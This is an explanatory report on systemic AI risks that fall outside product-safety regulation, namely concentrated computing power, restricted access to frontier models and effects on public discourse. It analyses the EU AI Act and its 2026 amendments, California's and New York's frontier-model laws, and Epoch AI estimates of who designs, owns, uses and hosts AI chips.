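# Systemic AI risks outside product-safety regulation: computing power, access to frontier models and public discourse

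## What are systemic risks, and what does regulating AI as a product mean?

A systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, such as a banking sector, a market or a country's public debate, breaks down or suffers lasting damage. It differs from the risk that a single device injures its user. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses both kinds of risk. A medical AI tool can misjudge a patient, which is a danger similar to that of a badly made toaster or lift. Lawmakers have long handled such dangers by requiring companies to make a product safe before they sell it. The AI Act, the general AI law that the European Union adopted in 2024, mostly follows this method. Some large-scale dangers come instead from who owns the computing power on which AI depends, who may use the most capable models, and the combined effect of many AI systems on the information that the public reads.

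### Compute, models and weights

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists of a very large file of numbers (its parameters, or *weights*) and a program that does arithmetic with them. Developers set the weights by *training* the model, which means that computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights step by step to improve the model's outputs. Running the finished model to answer a request is called *inference*. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. Inference takes far less computing per request, but it continues for as long as the model is in use, and the total grows with the number of users.

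*Compute* means the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that both activities need. Researchers measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *Hyperscalers* are the owners of the very largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle).

Training with more compute has long produced better models, and it still does. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by over 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come after the initial training, partly from letting a model use more compute on intermediate steps before it answers. More compute therefore helps both when a developer builds the model and whenever somebody runs it. A group that obtained a first-rate model but had few chips would get only part of the benefit.

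A *general-purpose AI model* can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so today's frontier model will not remain one for long. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can refuse a customer or cut one off. Others publish the weights for download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*. Anyone with enough compute can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

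### Systemic risk, from banks to AI

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, gave one of its most cited definitions: the probability of breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. They found that economists used the term for three different events. In the first, a big shock hits nearly every bank at once. In the second, Bank A defaults, and the loss uses up Bank B's capital, so B can no longer pay Bank C. In the third, one bank's failure affects others indirectly, because its investors pull their money out of all banks with similar holdings until they have worked out which ones are sound.

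Kaufman and Scott were sceptical that bank failures spread like falling dominoes. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. Congressional staff estimated that, if the government had not rescued creditors, a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made 27 banks insolvent. A loss of ten cents would have made none insolvent. In the American record, trouble spread almost only to banks with similar exposures. Kaufman and Scott were writing five years before the 2008 crisis, so their argument does not cover it. The distinction between chain reactions and shared exposure is still useful for AI, where shared exposure is often the closer analogy. A thousand firms that build on the same model share its errors, even if they have no dealings with one another.

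After the crisis, the term entered EU law. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board and, in the wording in force since 2019, defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy and the internal market. The board collects information about the whole system, ranks the dangers, and issues warnings and recommendations, but it does not approve financial products. A legal definition did not settle what the term means in practice, however. Six years after *What Is Systemic Risk*, *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally* found the concept still too "vague and amorphous" for regulators to identify which firms were dangerous.

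For AI, the most developed attempt to make it less vague is that of Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They compared definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them:

- **Scale.** The harm reaches large parts of a system, not a few people in it.
- **Collective harm.** The damage can exceed the sum of the individual injuries. If people stop trusting any source of news, society has lost something that no single reader could claim compensation for.
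- **Irreversibility.** A later correction may fail to restore the earlier state.
- **Complexity.** The parts of the system interact, so a local failure can spread in ways that nobody can fully predict from its cause.

The criteria have no thresholds and do not specify how many a risk must meet, so applying them takes a good deal of judgement. Hacker and colleagues applied them to large-scale discrimination, false AI outputs and environmental damage, but not to the ownership of chips or restricted access to models. Whether those two risks meet the criteria therefore has to be argued. The AI Act's legal definition is narrower and ties systemic risk to the most capable general-purpose models.

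### How product-safety regulation works

Suppose a small company wants to sell a plush bear with a voice box in France and Poland. The European Union's new toy safety rules, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), apply from August 2030. Until then, a 2009 directive prescribes broadly the same sequence of steps.

It begins with *essential requirements*, which fix a result and leave the design to the manufacturer. The bear must not endanger anyone's health or safety when a child uses it as intended or in some other foreseeable way, and more specific requirements cover choking, fire, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. Technical details, such as how hard a tug a glass eye must withstand, belong in *harmonised standards*, which the European standards organisations write, according to the European Commission's summary of the toy rules. If the bear meets a standard, the law presumes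 that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

The company then analyses the bear's hazards and shows that the bear complies, a step called the *conformity assessment*. The company may do the checking itself if standards cover every relevant hazard and it has followed them. Otherwise, an independent testing organisation, called a *notified body*, must examine the design. The company compiles the technical documentation, marks the bear with a model or batch number and its own name and address, and adds the CE mark, which is its declaration that the toy satisfies the law. It may *place the bear on the market*, meaning supply it in the EU for the first time, only after completing these steps. Neither France nor Poland may then keep a compliant bear out on safety grounds.

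The next stage is *market surveillance*. National authorities can demand the documents, and they can act against a bear that turns out to be dangerous even if it passed every specific test. The company must also act if it has reason to believe that the bear does not comply, by fixing the fault, withdrawing the bears still on their way to shops, or *recalling* those that customers already have.

If the voice box contains an AI system, the AI Act also applies, and the company will find much of it familiar. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the EU's general product-safety framework. The EU's market-surveillance regulation covers AI systems because officials must read every mention of "product" in it as including them. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, questioned the fit in early 2024. Its analysis *The European Union AI Act* argued that product-safety law suits things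 with a single purpose, because somebody can assess the risks of that purpose. Nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model.

### What the method takes for granted

Product-safety regulation assumes an identifiable product, someone responsible for it, and a harm that investigators can trace to a fault in it. A plush bear easily meets these conditions, but AI sometimes has difficulty meeting them, even where the Act clearly applies.

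Product testing depends on knowing which items count as the same product, and this is harder to establish for AI systems. All toy bears of one model share a manufacturer, a design, materials and a type number, so testing one gives information about the rest. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. When an outbreak of disease changes the patient population, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes without the provider's supervision. The provider insists that this is still the system that passed the assessment, but many of the clinicians disagree. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so the law does define when an updated system becomes a new one, though applying the definition takes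 judgement. Ferrario finds a larger gap when two versions exist side by side, because the Act contains no test of its own for whether they count as the same system.

Responsibility is also hard to assign in this example, because two organisations changed the model. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues more generally that product-safety rules are based on the assumption of a clear chain of control from manufacturer to product, and that this assumption weakens once a system keeps adapting after the sale.

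The notion of a *defect* comes from liability law, which decides who pays after an injury. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) sets out the American version. A product may have a manufacturing defect (one unit was made incorrectly), a design defect (every unit has a feature that brings more risk than benefit) or inadequate warnings. To prove a design defect, the injured person usually has to show that a safer, affordable alternative design existed. EU safety law is broader because authorities may act on a risk before anyone is hurt. But they too look for the cause inside the product, and the remedies are to repair, withdraw or recall it.

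### Three risks that escape the method

**Computing power.** In early 2024 the French AI developer Mistral made an agreement with Microsoft. Bruegel cited it as an example of a common bargain, in which a start-up gets expensive computing infrastructure from a large technology company and the large company gets access to the start-up's model. If most developers depend on a few such suppliers, those suppliers can influence who builds advanced AI and on what terms, and one supplier's failure or refusal affects many developers at the same time. This dependence is not a defect that a product recall could fix, because it remains even if every chip in the data centre works perfectly and every model trained there passes its tests. Bruegel saw vigorous competition among model developers at the time, and thought that dominance had perhaps emerged only in computing infrastructure.

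**Access to frontier models.** Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies chose to add safeguards and release the models, but they could also have kept them for themselves or supplied only a few chosen partners. If a company keeps a model for itself, there may be no product on the market. The law firm Cooley (2022) notes that under the Commission's long-standing guide to EU product rules, a company that makes something for its own use does not place it on the market, although Cooley also found a newer passage in the guide that seems to conflict with this. This matters for AI because a developer can get much of a model's value from using it inside the company (*internal deployment*). When a developer supplies a few approved organisations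 (*trusted access*), a product does change hands. Product law can then require that the model be safe for those who receive it, but it does not entitle anyone else to access.

**Public discourse.** ChatGPT once falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Hacker and colleagues consider this a serious harm, but not a systemic one as long as such cases stay exceptional. Existing law can also address it, because there is a victim, a false statement and a company whose model generated it. Search engines such as Microsoft's Bing have now built AI-written answers into their results. Hacker and colleagues see a systemic risk here because a small rate of plausible errors, repeated across many services and an enormous number of searches, can wear down the facts that people hold in common. No single provider is then responsible for the overall effect, and hardly any of it can be traced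 to a particular output. It is also hard to call these errors a "defect", because current language models produce some falsehoods when they are working normally. The argument supports the mechanism better than the amount of damage, since Hacker and colleagues give error rates for individual models but no measurement of public knowledge.

Researchers had described these risks before the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 documents, selected from 1,452, to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. One category is "Power", the concentration of military, economic or political power in the hands of those who control AI. Another is "Information", large-scale influence on communication and on how people come to know things. Computing power and access to models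 have no separate category but are covered by sources of risk such as "Dependency on providers" and "Winner-take-all dynamics". The taxonomy also includes "Complex attribution and responsibility", the difficulty of assigning blame when many parties are involved in a system.

The taxonomy records what academics were writing about. Uuk and colleagues did a rapid first review, included many documents that had not been peer reviewed, and did not assess how plausible the risks were. Researchers have not since agreed on which risks count as systemic. Bengio and colleagues include risks to labour markets and human autonomy, but put influence and manipulation under malicious use. Uuk and colleagues also observe that, unlike the banking cases, most of the systemic risks in their literature build up gradually, as climate change does. There may therefore be no single day on which an authority could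 see that something had failed.

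## Which systemic risks does the EU AI Act cover, and which does it leave out?

The AI Act defines systemic risk in its own way, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover only dangers that meet every part of that definition. The EU wrote most of the law to regulate individual AI systems. According to Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), lawmakers added the idea of systemic risk late, after ChatGPT had appeared. The Act therefore has separate rules for systems and models, which apply under different conditions and from different dates.

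### An internal-market law

The EU may legislate only where its treaties give it the power. For the AI Act, that power comes mainly from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace diverging national rules with common ones so that its internal market works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and is based on the same article.

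For AI *systems*, meaning finished applications such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, the Act imposes stricter duties the more dangerous the use. It bans a few practices outright. It allows *high-risk* systems only after much the same procedure as for the plush bear. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product such as a toy or a lift (Annex I), or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, which include recruitment, policing and influencing elections. Chatbots and some other systems must meet transparency requirements, and most AI systems have hardly any duties.

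The duties for the Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market when the duties take effect stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

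The rules for general-purpose *models* in Chapter V have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change the main articles. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

### The definition and its disputed words

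*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets four conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
- This impact results from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
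- It can spread at scale across the value chain, that is, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Which systemic risks the Act covers depends largely on the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues read in three ways. If "risk" means a whole category, such as cyberattacks or disinformation, very little would qualify, because older models can help with those too. "Risk" could also mean a level of risk, since the Act defines it as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A danger would then be specific to the most advanced models if they make it significantly greater than other models do. On the broadest reading, the most advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, even if older models share it. The ability to write text would then be enough, so large-scale falsehood and discrimination could count as systemic risks.

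Suppose an older model gives a would-be bioweapon maker almost no help and a new one gives a lot. If the definition depends on the level of risk, this risk is systemic because the new model increases it. Now suppose both models state a falsehood in two answers out of a hundred. The damage to public knowledge may be considerable, but it falls outside the definition because the new model has not increased it.

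Hacker and colleagues prefer the generous reading but conclude that the comparison of levels prevails. Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough, and the Commission's guidelines treat such capabilities as found only in the most advanced models. Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives some support to the generous reading. It lists harmful discrimination and disinformation at scale as examples of systemic risk, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats them. These examples are still compatible with a comparison of levels if better models make disinformation markedly worse, so the legal interpretation depends partly on an empirical question.

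Because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, last year's model can also drop out of the category when a stronger one appears, even though people use it exactly as before and it is no less dangerous. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving-target problem. They propose that the law define systemic risk by the damage and state separately, for practical reasons such as sparing small companies, which models carry extra duties.

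They also object to the condition about the Union market. If "market" means commerce, a risk to elections or to equal treatment counts only when it also disrupts business. They prefer to read the market as a space constructed by law that includes fundamental rights. The definition's reference to rights and society supports this reading, but a significant effect on the market remains a separate condition. The treaty did not require lawmakers to include that condition, since the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also rests on Article 114 and does not contain it.

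### The compute threshold

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore lands almost exactly on the line:

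6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Commission bases its own designations on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One criterion is reach, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

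The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defend it as a single number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. They use 10²³ FLOP, which is lower than the systemic-risk threshold, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Critics doubt that training compute tracks danger. Hacker and colleagues point out that developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, and that a small model embedded in critical infrastructure may matter more than a huge one that hardly anyone uses. Training compute also does not capture what a model gains from computing for longer before it answers. Carey criticizes the Act for sorting models into only two classes, with or without systemic risk, although it grades systems by level of risk.

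These criticisms are fair, but a threshold is still useful because a company can use it to determine in advance whether it should contact the regulator, which it could not do from the term "high-impact capabilities" alone. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold as technology changes, and can designate a smaller model with an equivalent impact, but both powers apply only to models.

### What providers must do

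*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from a model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

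Article 55 does not list the risks, so providers turn to the Code of Practice of July 2025 to identify them. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to Hacker and colleagues, signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity, the same legal advantage that a toy maker gets from following a harmonised standard. But the preamble to the Omnibus states that the codes have limited legal effect and do not grant this presumption, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

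During the drafting, people disagreed about whether the Code should concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise. Appendix 1.1 names five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.4 then specifies only four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
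- loss of control over a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Fundamental rights are not listed separately here and are rarely mentioned except in connection with manipulation. Providers must still run a process to identify further risks across all five types, so discrimination, for example, can still be covered, but this depends largely on what the provider finds. Carey sees a general weakness in this arrangement. Lawmakers were unsure which risks general-purpose models would create, so they left the term "systemic risk" open, and this left much of the decision to the companies they wanted to regulate.

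### A tenth of the world's AI chips

The EU AI Act would not regulate the purchase if one company bought a tenth of the world's AI chips and rented out those it did not need. Because chips are neither AI systems nor models, buying them does not trigger the duties the Act imposes on those who supply, import, distribute or use AI systems and on those who supply general-purpose models.

If a company trains a large model and sells access to it in the EU, the model comes under Chapter V. But the chapter counts only the compute used to train the model, not the computing power the company owns. Ten thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would reach the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in roughly a month. The legal result is the same if the company owns ten million more chips elsewhere. The cybersecurity duty covers physical infrastructure in order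 to protect the model against attack, so a company could comply fully while refusing every competitor access to its data centres.

### A model that nobody else may use

According to *Recital 97*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the duties for models begin once the provider places the model on the market. *EU AI Act* (2024), the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, defines this as the first supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. On this wording alone, the law does not cover a model that only its developer's own engineers use, even if it was trained far above the threshold.

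Recital 97 partly closes the gap. A model counts as being on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes the provider's own use in the Union. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential for serving others and do not affect people's rights, but it also states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The natural reading is that a frontier developer cannot use the exemption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also applies the duties to internal processes that are essential for a service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union.

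A company that uses its unreleased model to help build the next one still has a good argument that the Act does not apply, because it can call this use development. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models at that stage. A recital helps interpret the articles but cannot add a duty to them. If the staff and servers are all in the United States, it is also hard to find any supply or use in the Union. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

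Internal models are therefore partly covered. A model that runs behind a European service almost certainly comes under the rules, even if no customer can use it directly. The case for covering a research-only model outside the EU is weak. Article 55 refers to risks from "development", so a provider that later releases such a model in Europe must also assess risks that arise before the release, but this is of little help if the provider never releases it.

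The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Government use for other purposes, such as deciding on welfare payments, is not exempt. Chapter V also still applies to a commercial model that an army uses, because the military use is not exclusive and the exclusion covers systems, not models. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, national security is difficult to distinguish from public security in practice, and other laws will probably limit the exclusion somewhat. Even so, the most secret uses of the most capable models are the most likely to fall outside the Act.

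### A million lawful election texts

Suppose that in the month before an election, thousands of people, campaigns and companies use a dozen different models to write a million posts and articles. Each text is lawful, and whoever publishes it agrees with it. Three parts of the Act might apply.

The Act's ban on manipulation has been in force since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A secret system that impersonates voters' friends might meet these conditions, but an ordinary campaign article does not, even if it is one of a hundred thousand.

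Annex III reaches further and classifies as high-risk any system whose intended purpose is to influence an election or how people vote. It exempts tools whose output does not reach voters directly, such as software for planning campaign logistics. The provider defines the intended purpose, so a general chatbot is normally not covered. A campaign that turns the chatbot into a persuasion system may itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that follow. These duties begin only in December 2027, and a persuasion system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. People who use AI in a personal capacity have no duties as users. Most importantly, the rules govern the quality of each system, such as its risk management and human oversight, but set no limit on the combined effect of all systems.

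That leaves Chapter V, under which harmful manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks. A provider must examine whether its model could distort what large numbers of people believe or do. This duty covers a frontier model that is unusually persuasive, but it fits the million texts badly if older models could have written them just as well. Hacker and colleagues also note that the Act addresses risks that pass down the value chain, from a model into the applications built on it, whereas a claim in public debate spreads from user to user. Each of the dozen providers could properly find that its own model adds little, and nobody would have to assess their combined effect.

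The Act therefore covers this case only partly. It can reach a deceptive system, a dedicated persuasion tool or an unusually manipulative model, but not the volume of AI content. Duties to label AI content and the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms also apply. Under the Omnibus, AI built into these platforms is assessed first under the European Union's platform rules. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, power to inspect and fine the providers of these systems. These changes improve the enforcement of existing duties but add no duty to examine public debate as a whole.

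### Does "society as a whole" fill the gap?

A defender of the Act could object that it is more flexible than these cases suggest. Lawmakers included harm to society as a whole so that they would not need to foresee every danger. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, and the Code requires providers to look beyond the four specified risks. The objection has some merit, especially for public discourse, since the Act's preamble mentions disinformation.

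The phrase describes who is harmed, though, and the other conditions must still be met. Ownership of chips does not meet the first of them, because although it may well harm society, the harm does not come from the capabilities of a particular model. A different owner would remove the harm without any change to the model's weights.

It is unclear whether the Act covers exclusive access to a model. If one company alone has a model that finds security holes or makes discoveries faster than any rival, its advantage does come from high-impact capabilities, because a monopoly on an outdated model would give it little advantage. But a model that its owner withholds does not spread across a value chain, which is the last condition. A court might interpret that condition flexibly, and the company's products could carry the advantage into the market. Article 55 would then require the provider to mitigate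 the risk. For weapons or cyberattacks, a standard mitigation is to let fewer people use the model, and the Act has no rule for deciding when that restriction has become a danger itself.

Carey argues that the Act recognises systemic risk at the model level, while much of the harm occurs in systems, which may escape serious oversight unless they fall into a high-risk category. The election texts are an example. The phrase "society as a whole" lets a willing regulator ask a provider more questions about its model, but it doesn't extend that questioning to anyone else.

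### California and New York

The two main American state laws on frontier models are clearer than the AI Act and in most respects narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage *catastrophic risk*. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

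- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, covered harm to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage, through such weapons or through serious crimes that a model commits largely on its own. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including in how it defines catastrophic risk. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

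The laws in both states cover counterparts to three of the four risks that the EU's Code specifies. Neither law covers manipulation, or risks to fundamental rights or society as a whole, so the million election texts fall outside both. State law is less narrow on internal use. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from models that they use only inside the company, and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A developer therefore cannot avoid these duties by arguing that the model never reached the market, as it might under EU law.

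Neither state limits who may own chips or gives anyone a right to use a model, although SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. Because the harm must come from a single incident, gradual harm is also excluded, however large. For example, there would be no incident to report if most developers in a country came to depend on one supplier of compute, or if voters slowly stopped believing anything they read.

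## How concentrated is computing power for AI?

In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. A competitor, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), owns the data centre. Nvidia designed its chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them. Control over compute is therefore spread over at least four layers: the design and manufacture of chips, their ownership, their use, and the country where they are located. Some layers are far more concentrated than others.

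Most of the publicly available figures come from one research organisation, Epoch AI. Its estimates build on one another, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### Who designs and makes the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot when a model is running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by a new index that includes both, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

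Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for over 13 million, or roughly two-thirds, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, accounted for almost 4 million, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google's share may have grown since then. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

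Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design competing AI chips but depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts its share of advanced chips at 90%. The map also lists the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins this memory to the processor in an advanced packaging step.

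The supply chain as a whole looks much more diverse, but this diversity gives little protection because production stops if one irreplaceable supplier fails. *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from Georgetown University's ETO research project, counts 274 companies in North America, Europe and East Asia.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American hyperscalers.

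Nvidia does not publish what each customer buys, so Epoch AI has to infer it. It first estimates total chip sales from the chip companies' revenue and prices, then divides the chips among the buyers. For Microsoft, it relied mainly on two outside estimates. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024, compared with 224,000 for Meta. Epoch checked such figures against the companies' capital spending and Nvidia's statements, and estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. It then ran the calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The headline figures are the medians, and the intervals contain 90% of the results.

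These figures count chips from the time of sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch also attributes some data centres to a technology company that owns them jointly with outside investors.

The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia reported that other customers drove its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. The estimates also go out of date quickly. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about two-thirds of the compute that exists in December 2026 will be too new to be included in the estimates.

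Ownership of AI computing power has shifted from the public sector to private companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of about 500 large systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their frontier laboratories get only part of them. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Microsoft itself rents some of the chips it rents out from smaller cloud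 companies.

The owner of the chips decides who gets them when a contract ends, but until then a developer that rents them can largely use them as it likes. Hyperscalers therefore have less day-to-day control than ownership figures suggest, though usage figures make developers look more independent than they are.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

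| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

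The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this figure by assuming that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. As a check, it also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the first result.

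For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, but so could a mistake in the memo. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main uncertainty is how the parent companies divide their chips.

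Some of the uncertainty is about whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI does not control these chips, but including them could add up to a quarter to its total.

More recent spending figures suggest that Anthropic has been catching up. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with about threefold for OpenAI, which had committed to about $50 billion for the whole of 2026.

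### Where they are

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China had 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Epoch has since tracked AI chips through customs records, which is possible because nearly all advanced ones are packaged in Taiwan. By this method, 72% of the compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is about 18% when Epoch counts chips instead of performance,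 because China relies more on weaker chips. The customs figures and the supercomputer dataset measure different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% is not evidence that China's share fell.

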